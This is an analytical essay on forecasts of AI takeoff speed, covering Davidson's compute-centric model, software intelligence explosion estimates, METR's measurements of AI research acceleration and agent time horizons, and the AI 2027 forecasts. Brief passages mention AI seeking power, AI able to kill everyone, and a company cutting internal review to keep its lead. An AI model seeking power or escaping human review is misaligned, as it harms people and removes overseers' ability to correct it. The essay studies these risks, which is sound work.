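Davidson based his estimates of the gap partly on language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and people could try both. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Evidence from brain size suggested a smaller gap. Studies of people imply that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 110, if the relationship held that far beyond the data. A model ten times as large needs about a hundred times as much training compute, which gives a gap of two orders of magnitude.

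Other considerations could also narrow or widen the gap. If companies find it hard to hand over part of a job, they may not use AI much until it can do nearly the whole job, which would narrow the gap. But if some work requires training AI on tasks that last a month instead of ten seconds, the gap could exceed five orders of magnitude.

An unnamed expert reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought much of this evidence addressed the wrong question. The gap depends on how much harder the hardest paid task is for AI than the easiest. Progress within one field, such as the board game Go, reveals little about this difference, because AI surpassed the best people in some fields before it was useful in others. The reviewer added that several of the estimates were lower limits. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two and another shows that it is at least four, the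 conclusion should be at least four, not an average of three.

This criticism is convincing, and it implies a slower takeoff than Davidson's best guess. But it doesn't give a better estimate, because nobody had ranked the economy's tasks by how much training they require.

### Research that gets harder

To project better chips and algorithms, Davidson used what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. Progress in it comes from research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If *R* is all the research done so far and *A* is the efficiency it has produced, then

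*A* = constant × *R<sup>r</sup>*,

so efficiency doubles *r* times whenever cumulative research doubles. In terms of growth rates, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as cumulative research. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before.

For hardware, Davidson compared research spending with the computing power that a dollar buys. Each doubling of cumulative spending produced about seven doublings of computing power per dollar between 1970 and 2008, but only about four between 2008 and 2018. He used 5.2 doublings, based on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, and assumed this number would fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

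The evidence for the software figure is weaker. OpenAI researchers found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Combined with a rough estimate that research spending grew by 20% a year, this implies an *r* of about 2.5. Davidson halved it to 1.25, following Cotra, who reasoned that researchers get quick feedback on image recognition but have never trained a transformative AI. At 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 74% more research than the last. His simulations allowed values from 0.8 to 5.

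Davidson expected investment to surge once governments and companies "wake up" to AI's potential, which he assumed would happen when AI could automate about 6% of tasks. The next table gives his best guesses for growth rates after that point, before counting any help from AI. The rates are continuous, so they can be added together. A quantity growing at 69% doubles every year.

| What grows | Yearly rate | Orders of magnitude per year |
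|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| Share of the world's chips used in the largest training run | 75%, until it reaches a ceiling | 0.33 |
| Computing power per dollar | 25% at first, then rising | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |
| Total | 153% | 0.67 |

These are guesses based on loose comparisons. For chip spending, for example, Davidson looked at how fast munitions production grew in the Second World War and how long it takes to build a chip factory. The share of chips used in one training run matters most at first, but it can't grow for long. He thought it could realistically reach at most about 10% of the world's computing.

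These rates are enough to work out the length of a crossing by hand. If developers can increase that share tenfold before they reach the ceiling, doing so at 75% a year takes about three years. Effective compute grows by about two orders of magnitude in that time, leaving two more. Once the share stops growing, total growth drops to 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, but faster hardware progress raises the average to about 0.4. The second half therefore takes five years, and the whole crossing takes eight.

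### When AI does part of the research

The eight years assume that people do all the research, even as AI becomes able to do most of it. To include AI's contribution, Davidson divided research into many small tasks and let AI take over a growing fraction, *f*. In the simplest version, the amount of software research done in a year is

*I* = *L*<sup>1−*f*</sup> × *C<sup>f</sup>*,

where *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is the effective compute running AI researchers. At *f* = 0, only people matter, and at *f* = 1, only AI does.

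Effective compute grows much faster than the number of people, so research speeds up as *f* rises. Better algorithms also make it possible both to train AI that can do more of the tasks and to run more copies on the same chips. Davidson calculated that once AI had automated about a quarter of the tasks, or somewhat more if the remaining human work held it back, it would contribute more to the growth of research than extra people do.

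Hardware research works the same way, except that laboratories and equipment, which AI cannot replace, account for about 30% of the tasks. In the full model, software research also needs computing hardware for experiments, which limits the gains from adding AI researchers.

Automating half the tasks in research at least doubles its output, because people can concentrate on the other half. In general, automating a fraction *f* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *f*). With unlimited AI workers, Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output gives a maximum of 1/(1 − *f*)<sup>3</sup>, which is eightfold when half the tasks are automated.

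Now consider the same crossing with the minimum speed-up. For simplicity, suppose each order of magnitude automates another 20% of tasks and would take two years to cross without AI.

| Tasks AI can do | Average speed-up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 1.4 times | 17 months |
| 40% to 60% | 2 times | 12 months |
| 60% to 80% | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| 80% to 100% | 10 times | 2 months |

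AI now crosses the gap in 3.2 years instead of eight, covering the second half in less than ten months. The calculation overstates the acceleration by applying the speed-up to spending as well as research and by ignoring that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, but it also understates it by using the minimum speed-up. In Davidson's simulations, which deal with both problems, automation also made takeoff about 2.5 times faster.

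### Three years, give or take a factor of four

With Davidson's best guess for every input, the full simulation gave a takeoff of about five years. Without help from AI, the takeoff would have lasted about twelve years, longer than in the hand calculation because the simulation includes more delays and bottlenecks.

He then ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff fell to 2.9 years, for two reasons. He had rejected combinations in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, which reduced the typical gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. In some runs, research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up its own development when the measured takeoff period began.

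| Percentile | Main simulations | If full automation needs much less compute | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

The second column of results uses a median requirement of about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of about 10<sup>36</sup>. For the last column, Davidson adjusted the main results by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly because AI might improve in a jump. Otherwise, he made takeoff about 30% longer to allow for practical delays.

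Roughly two-thirds of the main simulations give a takeoff of less than five years, and almost none gives one of less than three months, so most of the probability falls in the range of months to years. But the simulations only vary Davidson's guesses for the inputs to his own equations, so they provide little evidence about whether the equations are right.

The compute needed for full automation affected the length of takeoff more than any other input. If the requirement is low, the gap can't be large, because AI in 2022 was already partway there. Developers would also reach the 20% point while the largest training run still used a tiny share of the world's chips. A single company could then buy most of a year's output from a leading chipmaker, train a model with a hundred times as much compute as anyone had used before, and cross much of the gap at once. The size of the gap had the second-largest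 effect, followed by how much less productive research becomes when many people do it at once, and then by the returns to software research.

If the requirement for 100% AI stays fixed, a wider gap means that 20% AI arrives earlier. Takeoff then lasts longer, but it also ends sooner because AI starts helping with research earlier.

### After the last task

Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do every cognitive task to far surpassing people in less than a year. He estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency took about 40,000 researcher-years in the early 2020s, and that it might take 100 times as many, or four million, by the time AI could do all the work. On cautious assumptions, developers could then run 100 million AI researchers, who would complete the doubling in about two weeks, although Davidson wrote about a month. Slow experiments and training runs could delay them, but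 he still thought a year would be enough. Whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on the returns to research.

Bostrom measured takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. By that measure, Davidson's takeoff would therefore last only months, and most of the years in his model would come before it. People would still have several years of rapid change in which to prepare, if they recognized what was happening.

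People might have less than three years to prepare. Davidson guessed that an AI would have to be able to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks before it could threaten humanity by seeking power. In the hand calculation, AI reaches 70% about five months before the three years end at 100%. He also thought clear warnings of danger would probably come some time after the 20% point.

Slow adoption could also keep most of the interval from showing up in economic data. Davidson expected the period between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implied, and "plausibly negative", meaning that AI might be able to kill everyone before it added that much. This is a version of Kokotajlo's objection to economic measures. The model also can't directly estimate when AI would become that dangerous, because it has no variable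 for deception, persuasion or an AI's awareness of its own situation.

### Can research absorb that many workers?

Trent Kannegieter, who presented his criticisms of the model to Davidson, gave five arguments for later dates in his *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*. One was that Davidson had underestimated how hard it is to divide research among many workers. For example, rival companies repeat each other's experiments, and some steps have to wait for others.

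Davidson represents this loss by raising the yearly research effort to a power between 0 and 1. At 0.7, twice as many researchers get 62% more done, while at 0.1 they get only 7% more done. Kannegieter found that lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years. A commenter who tried the same change with other settings got a delay of two or three years, and Kannegieter agreed that his five-year figure held only for Davidson's best guesses.

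A value of 0.1 is extreme, and using it without also changing *r* would no longer fit the record of past progress, which determines only the product of this power and *r*. If researchers had always gotten in each other's way that badly, each useful unit of research must have achieved much more than Davidson assumed, so *r* should be seven times as high. His forecasts of steady progress would then hardly change, although research would respond more slowly to a sudden increase in effort.

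Kannegieter's argument is stronger if research will be harder to divide among AIs than it was among humans. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason it might be. Useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing and coordinating their work. In the past, researchers were usually scarcer. If automation supplies millions of them within a year or two, coordination could become the limit, and the historical record would be a poor guide. Teams of AI agents are an attempt to raise that limit, but nobody knows whether such methods would improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If they didn't, the last stages of the crossing, which take only months in the hand calculation, would lengthen the most.

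Kannegieter also expected shortages of training data in areas such as robotics, and thought AI was still a breakthrough or two away from abstract reasoning. AI systems' gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad weaken the doubt about reasoning. Data shortages remain a real omission from Davidson's model, as he acknowledged. His equations include chips, money and researchers but not data, and the supply of good data doesn't necessarily double every year or two as chips do.

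### Does effective compute measure ability?

Davidson assumed that some amount of computing would have been enough for full automation with the methods of 2020, and that every later discovery only reduces that amount. The unnamed reviewer doubted this because prompting a language model to reason step by step, for example, seemed like a new kind of thinking rather than a way to do the old kind with less computing. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if another such trick had led to full automation within a few years.

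The reviewer also questioned multiplying hardware by software, because a better algorithm may help more in larger training runs. A 2021 study compared transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. When a transformer's computing increased tenfold, an LSTM's had to increase about fifteenfold to match it. At that rate, the transformer's advantage would grow about 150-fold between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP, and three such inventions would together add a factor of several million that Davidson's multiplication leaves out. The figure is not reliable, because it extrapolates one comparison over twelve orders of magnitude, but the comparison shows that efficiency measured on small systems can badly understate progress on large ones.

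More thinking time can also substitute for training. OpenAI had found that generating a hundred answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model thirty times larger. Davidson estimated that such methods could reduce the training needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including this effect brought his best-guess date forward by about five years, but he left it out of his standard settings. The reviewer thought he should have included it.

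Davidson responded to the possibility of sudden advances mainly by giving them a probability: about 6% that AI would make more than ten years' worth of progress in one jump around the human level. The reviewer thought a much faster takeoff was quite likely, but also that if Davidson's framework was right, takeoff could be slower than Davidson calculated, because the gap was probably wider. A median of three years can be a reasonable compromise between those views even if neither makes three years especially likely.

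The reviewer compared the project to trying in 1750 to forecast the Industrial Revolution, and suggested starting the model in 2012 to see whether it reproduced the next ten years. That would be a weak test, because Davidson had taken several of the model's inputs from the same period.

### The inputs by late 2026

Davidson assumed slower progress for some inputs than the available measurements showed. Most studies of particular fields found that algorithms doubled in efficiency every one to two years, and his own estimate for superintelligence started from a doubling about once a year. For the crossing, he used a doubling time of a little over two years. Using one year in the hand calculation shortens the crossing without AI from eight years to just under six, and the crossing with AI from 3.2 years to 2.3. He also assumed that the share of AI chips used in the largest training run would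 grow half as fast as it had between 2012 and 2018, when it grew at about 150% a year, because he expected the engineering to become harder.

The timing of investment may differ more from Davidson's assumptions. In his model, spending surges once AI can automate 6% of tasks, which would be worth about $3 trillion a year. Companies began the data center boom that Furman described before AI had clearly raised productivity.

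In Davidson's model, early spending makes AI arrive sooner but makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. A single company can make the sudden crossing only if a large stock of chips is still unused at the 20% point. In 2022 he estimated that developers could still increase the largest training run's share of the world's computing by three to four orders of magnitude, and he expected only one to two orders of magnitude to remain by 2030. Each increase before the 20% point leaves less room for increases afterwards, when developers would have to rely more on new chip factories and better algorithms.

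## How automated AI research could shorten years to months

In Davidson's 2023 model, takeoff ends when AI can do every cognitive task, including all AI research. A company with such an AI could set it to improve its own algorithms. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which would improve the algorithms further. This software feedback loop needs no new chips or factories, so it could run much faster than the rest of the economy. It could also fade out if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the supply of AI researchers.

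Yudkowsky asked for work on this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His 2008 keyhole argument had relied on returns to self-improvement that he never estimated. He proposed that each side write down curves for the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. Each side could then state which curves it believed history had ruled out. He left most of the curves as an open problem.

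In 2025, the research nonprofit Forethought published two papers that quantified the software part of this loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether the loop would speed up once AI had fully automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated how fast and how far it would go.

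### Why the threshold is one

Both papers depend on *r*, a parameter from Davidson's 2023 model that measures how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before.

On a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Twice the workforce does the work in half the time, so each doubling takes

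2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the larger workforce just makes up for the harder problems, and progress continues at a steady exponential pace. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and below 1 each is slower.

As an illustration, suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table shows how long ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, would take.

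| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | *r* | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 35% longer | 0.7 | 27 years |
| The same | 1 | 60 months |
| 11% shorter | 1.2 | 38 months |
| 20% shorter | about 1.5 | 27 months |
| 39% shorter | 3.6 | 15 months |
| 50% shorter | infinite | 12 months |

The last row is a limit, because each doubling would take half as long as the one before only if ideas didn't get harder to find at all. So if the first doubling takes six months, every value of *r* from 1 upwards gives a time between one year and five. That is a wide range of values, whereas Yudkowsky's keyhole was supposed to be narrow. The loop could go faster than this limit only if doubling efficiency more than doubled the research done, for example by making each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run.

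The value of *r* matters more for rivalry between companies. Suppose a second company follows the same path six months behind, and neither copies the other. If *r* is 1, the leader's software is always twice as efficient as the rival's. If *r* is 2, it is about a hundred times as efficient after 20 months, when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

### Estimating *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers keep unusually good records of the changes they test.

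Davidson and Houlden treated anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible, with a median of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1, where the loop accelerates. At 0.4, ten doublings would take about 9,000 years if the first took six months.

I would be wary of any single estimate of *r*, and so were the people who made them.

The main difficulty is that vision researchers also gained far more computing power for their experiments over the same period. If the extra computing power caused part of the progress, an estimate based on attributing all the progress to research effort is too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

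### How long the first doubling would take

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. A six-month first doubling is only a third faster than the pace human researchers had already achieved, but Davidson and Houlden assumed that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

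All the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. With *r* at 1.2, an initial speed-up of 2 makes the first doubling take four months and all ten take about two years. A speed-up of 8 cuts the total to a little over six months, and a speed-up of 32 cuts it to about seven weeks, which is close to a foom. So as long as *r* is above 1, the initial speed-up affects the length of takeoff more than *r* does.

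Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with inputs drawn from their ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

These simulations also need an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits, since *r* must fall as the limits approach. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. In a reply to a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, he called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20% figure is therefore probably too low if the rest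 of the model is right, although some of its other assumptions may be too optimistic.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Forethought and researchers at Epoch AI disagree most about how much the need for experiments would slow automated AI research. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly for experiments and other development work rather than the final training of released models. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

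Economists have a standard way to describe such a limit. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *E* the amount of experimental computing, both equal to 1 at the start. If they matter equally at first, research output is

[½*L<sup>ρ</sup>* + ½*E<sup>ρ</sup>*]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>,

where *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. With *E* fixed and *L* unlimited, output can rise at most to (½)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup> when *ρ* is negative.

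| *ρ* | Maximum speed-up from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Small differences in *ρ* greatly change the maximum speed-up. Estimates of *ρ* for labour and capital in ordinary industries often imply that research could become at most a few times faster. Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research, because better researchers could choose more informative experiments, run them on smaller models, catch bugs beforehand and stop failing runs early. He expected *ρ* to be close to zero.

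Davidson also argued from history that if algorithmic progress depended on large experiments, it should have slowed. The largest training runs have grown so quickly that companies can afford no more experiments near that size than they could a decade ago, and perhaps fewer, yet algorithms have kept improving.

Evidence from past algorithmic progress points the other way. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from small models to measure how much each one contributed. Together with others from the literature, these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from innovations that help more at larger scale, above all the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A company that could not enlarge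 its training runs would miss much of this kind of gain, and small experiments might not reveal which ideas offer it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off between thinking and computing in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on staff and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, thinking easily replaced computing. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two became complements, so extra thinking was of little use without extra chips. The same data therefore support either side, depending on what counts as an experiment. Ho and Whitfill later argued in an Epoch AI essay that the debate needed new experiments.

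Progress could start rapidly even if research speed had a firm maximum. If automation immediately made research 5.7 times as fast, and it could go no faster, then with *r* at 1.2 and a previous doubling time of eight months, the first three doublings would take about eight months and the next three about four years. The initial burst would fall within the intermediate tempo.

### Training runs, stubborn tasks and chips

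The need to train each new model would slow the loop of AI improving AI, but not stop it, even if the research itself were instant. If each run takes three months and each generation is four times as efficient as the last, ten doublings take five runs, or 15 months. Davidson pointed out in a separate 2025 paper on retraining that developers could use part of each gain to shorten the next run. If they used half of every fourfold gain this way, each run would take half as long as the one before, and the whole series would finish in under six months, though each new AI would improve less than it could have.

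Tasks that AI can't do are a more serious obstacle. In the simplest version of Davidson's 2023 model, AI does a fraction *f* of research and a fixed number of people do the rest. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − *f*</sup> times as long as the last, so the loop accelerates only if *f* is greater than 1/*r*. If *r* is 1.2, AI would have to do more than 83% of the work. Research can still become faster below that share, but it will not keep accelerating on software alone.

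*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, compares the software loop with two others. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. The software loop would probably start first, because new chip designs have to be manufactured and new factories take years to build. Adding the other two loops raises the limit on how capable AI can eventually become.

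The order also affects who has power. Chip production involves many companies and countries, which would all have some leverage over an explosion that needed new chips. A software explosion could happen inside one company, on chips it already owned. Outsiders who tracked chip sales or economic output might see nothing unusual during the months when they most needed to act.

### What people have measured

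In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measured how AI affected programmers' speed. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Using it increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

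METR repeated the experiment with later tools. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range ran from 38% less to 9% more. METR distrusted this result because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept them out of the study, a problem that makes randomized trials harder to run as the tools become more useful.

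The first study is a good reason to doubt surveys. A post in *wunan's shortform* quotes a summary of an AI company's survey in which heavy users reported a median speed-up of 2 and a mean above 3. The reply there expressed disbelief, because METR had found that people overestimate such gains. METR (2026) similarly criticized a staff survey in a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

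Code output is also hard to translate into research progress. If programming takes half of researchers' time and they need the other half to decide what to program, even instant programming can only double their useful output. A much larger rise in code means either that the other half is not a strict limit or that much of the new code adds little. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, used this kind of reasoning to ask what Anthropic's rising code output implied about research. One commenter replied that developers might be testing more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

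Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

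This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter, but outsiders can check little of it. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public data are weaker. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

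Even if the pace did double, that does not measure *r*, because the company's stock of chips was not fixed and people still took part in the research. After one doubling, progress could still accelerate, hold steady or slow.

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work that October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It adds that AI is automating some components but that humans remain involved.

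A month later, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much broader than a loop that runs without people.

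Both statements can be true. When ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research just to keep progress steady, and AI may now do some of that research. AI would then be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. The setting may also matter, since a company has reasons to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Neither statement shows whether Anthropic is ahead or whether METR and Google measured different things.

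### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. The three don't regard existing institutions as fixed, and they want to make trials faster and more efficient.

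They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. Most tests of automated research use tasks whose answers a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, where nobody can say in advance what success looks like. They had frontier AI agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

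The rejected papers bear on the software loop. If choosing worthwhile questions is more than a sixth of research and AI can't do it, the automated share of research stays below the 83% threshold when *r* is 1.2. But the rejections show only that those agents couldn't do the whole job, not how much they could speed up a human team. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this help is already substantial. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve, which will be more informative than a single result.

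Their argument about institutions is strongest for effects that require the rest of society to change. An AI company does not need hospitals or regulators to adopt its AI before using it to write better algorithms. The company's own staff still review code, allocate chips and decide which results to trust, and this could limit the pace of research. But most of that review is at the company's discretion, unlike a clinical trial, so a company that feared losing its lead could do less of it.

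## Forecasts built on the progress of AI agents

Davidson's 2023 takeoff forecast relied on a guess about how much computing it would take to automate all cognitive work. Forecasters soon had something to measure instead, because developers were turning language models into agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment to work through a task in many steps. Researchers could test how long a task the best agents could finish, then extrapolate from the results to estimate when AI would take over AI research.

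The best-known early forecast of this kind, *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, came before such measurements existed. Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together multiplied effective compute by about ten each year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, to a bright high-school student. He thought that another jump of the same size, plus the gains from turning models into agents, could plausibly produce an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The weak point is the comparison with schoolchildren, since a school grade doesn't indicate how much of a researcher's job an AI can do.

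### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

METR introduced a more direct measure in March 2025. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can grade. It pays professionals to do most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve has the form

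chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>],

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. Those two figures imply a *β* of about two-thirds. On that curve, an agent would complete about 95% of tasks that take a person ten minutes and 31% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. It would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

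METR's 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the longer set of tasks that METR adopted in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, up from threefold a year before 2024. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, because part of the recent speed came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers can't keep increasing it at that rate once it takes up a large share of their computing.

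The best agents are also nearly too capable for the test to measure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It judged that companies' unreleased models were probably already at 16 hours or more. Even for public models, the 12-hour figure had a plausible range of 5 to 61 hours.

An AI with a 12-hour horizon cannot necessarily do 12 hours of a person's job. The people METR timed were new to each task, and somebody who already knew the project would often have been faster. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it against fixed criteria. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of passing runs illegitimate.

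In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host of the podcast AXRP raised a subtler problem with the timings. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a puzzle that only one person in 10,000 could solve would count as a one-hour task if that person solved it in an hour.

If these problems stay the same size from year to year, they affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. They matter most to a forecaster who has to say how long the horizon needs to be.

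### From time horizons to a superhuman coder

In 2020 Kokotajlo criticized economic measures of takeoff, and he later joined OpenAI. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a takeoff, and the numerical forecasts behind it.

The first forecast is for when a superhuman coder will arrive. With such an AI, a company could use 5% of its computing to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 15 minutes in March 2025, and assumed that such horizons were doubling every 4.5 months.

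They disagreed about how long the horizon would have to become. Eli Lifland's median estimate was ten years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. They were also unsure whether the doubling time would stay constant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that every doubling would take the same time, a 45% chance that each would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

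The next table shows how long the horizon would take to reach various lengths, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

| Horizon needed | If every doubling takes 4.5 months | If each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months |

The shape of the curve affects the forecast more than the disagreement over the required horizon does. With shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so requiring a horizon of 1,200 years instead of six weeks adds only a year. The starting horizon hardly matters either. An AI with a horizon of 15 milliseconds in March 2025 would reach a ten-year horizon less than seven months after one that started at 15 minutes.

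Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research along the way. With that speedup, both of their median dates for a superhuman coder fell in 2027.

#### Does the curve have to bend upwards?

On the podcast AXRP, Lifland gave two reasons to expect the doublings in AI's time horizon to get faster. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, but going from hundred-year tasks to five-hundred-year tasks would require few, because an AI that can do a hundred-year task must already be good at planning, noticing its mistakes and changing course. He also expects AI eventually to beat the best people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which it could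 never reach by doubling at a steady rate.

The second argument is sound if AI eventually surpasses people at everything, but it gives no date. The date depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, a figure Lifland said he had originally chosen because it seemed roughly reasonable. If each doubling took 2% less time instead, the horizon would become infinite in December 2043. When the host suggested that somebody with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the date in 2045, Lifland said the problem was unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend and how to extend it. He would expect the success curve to flatten as agents get better at long tasks, but thought this might not be happening yet.

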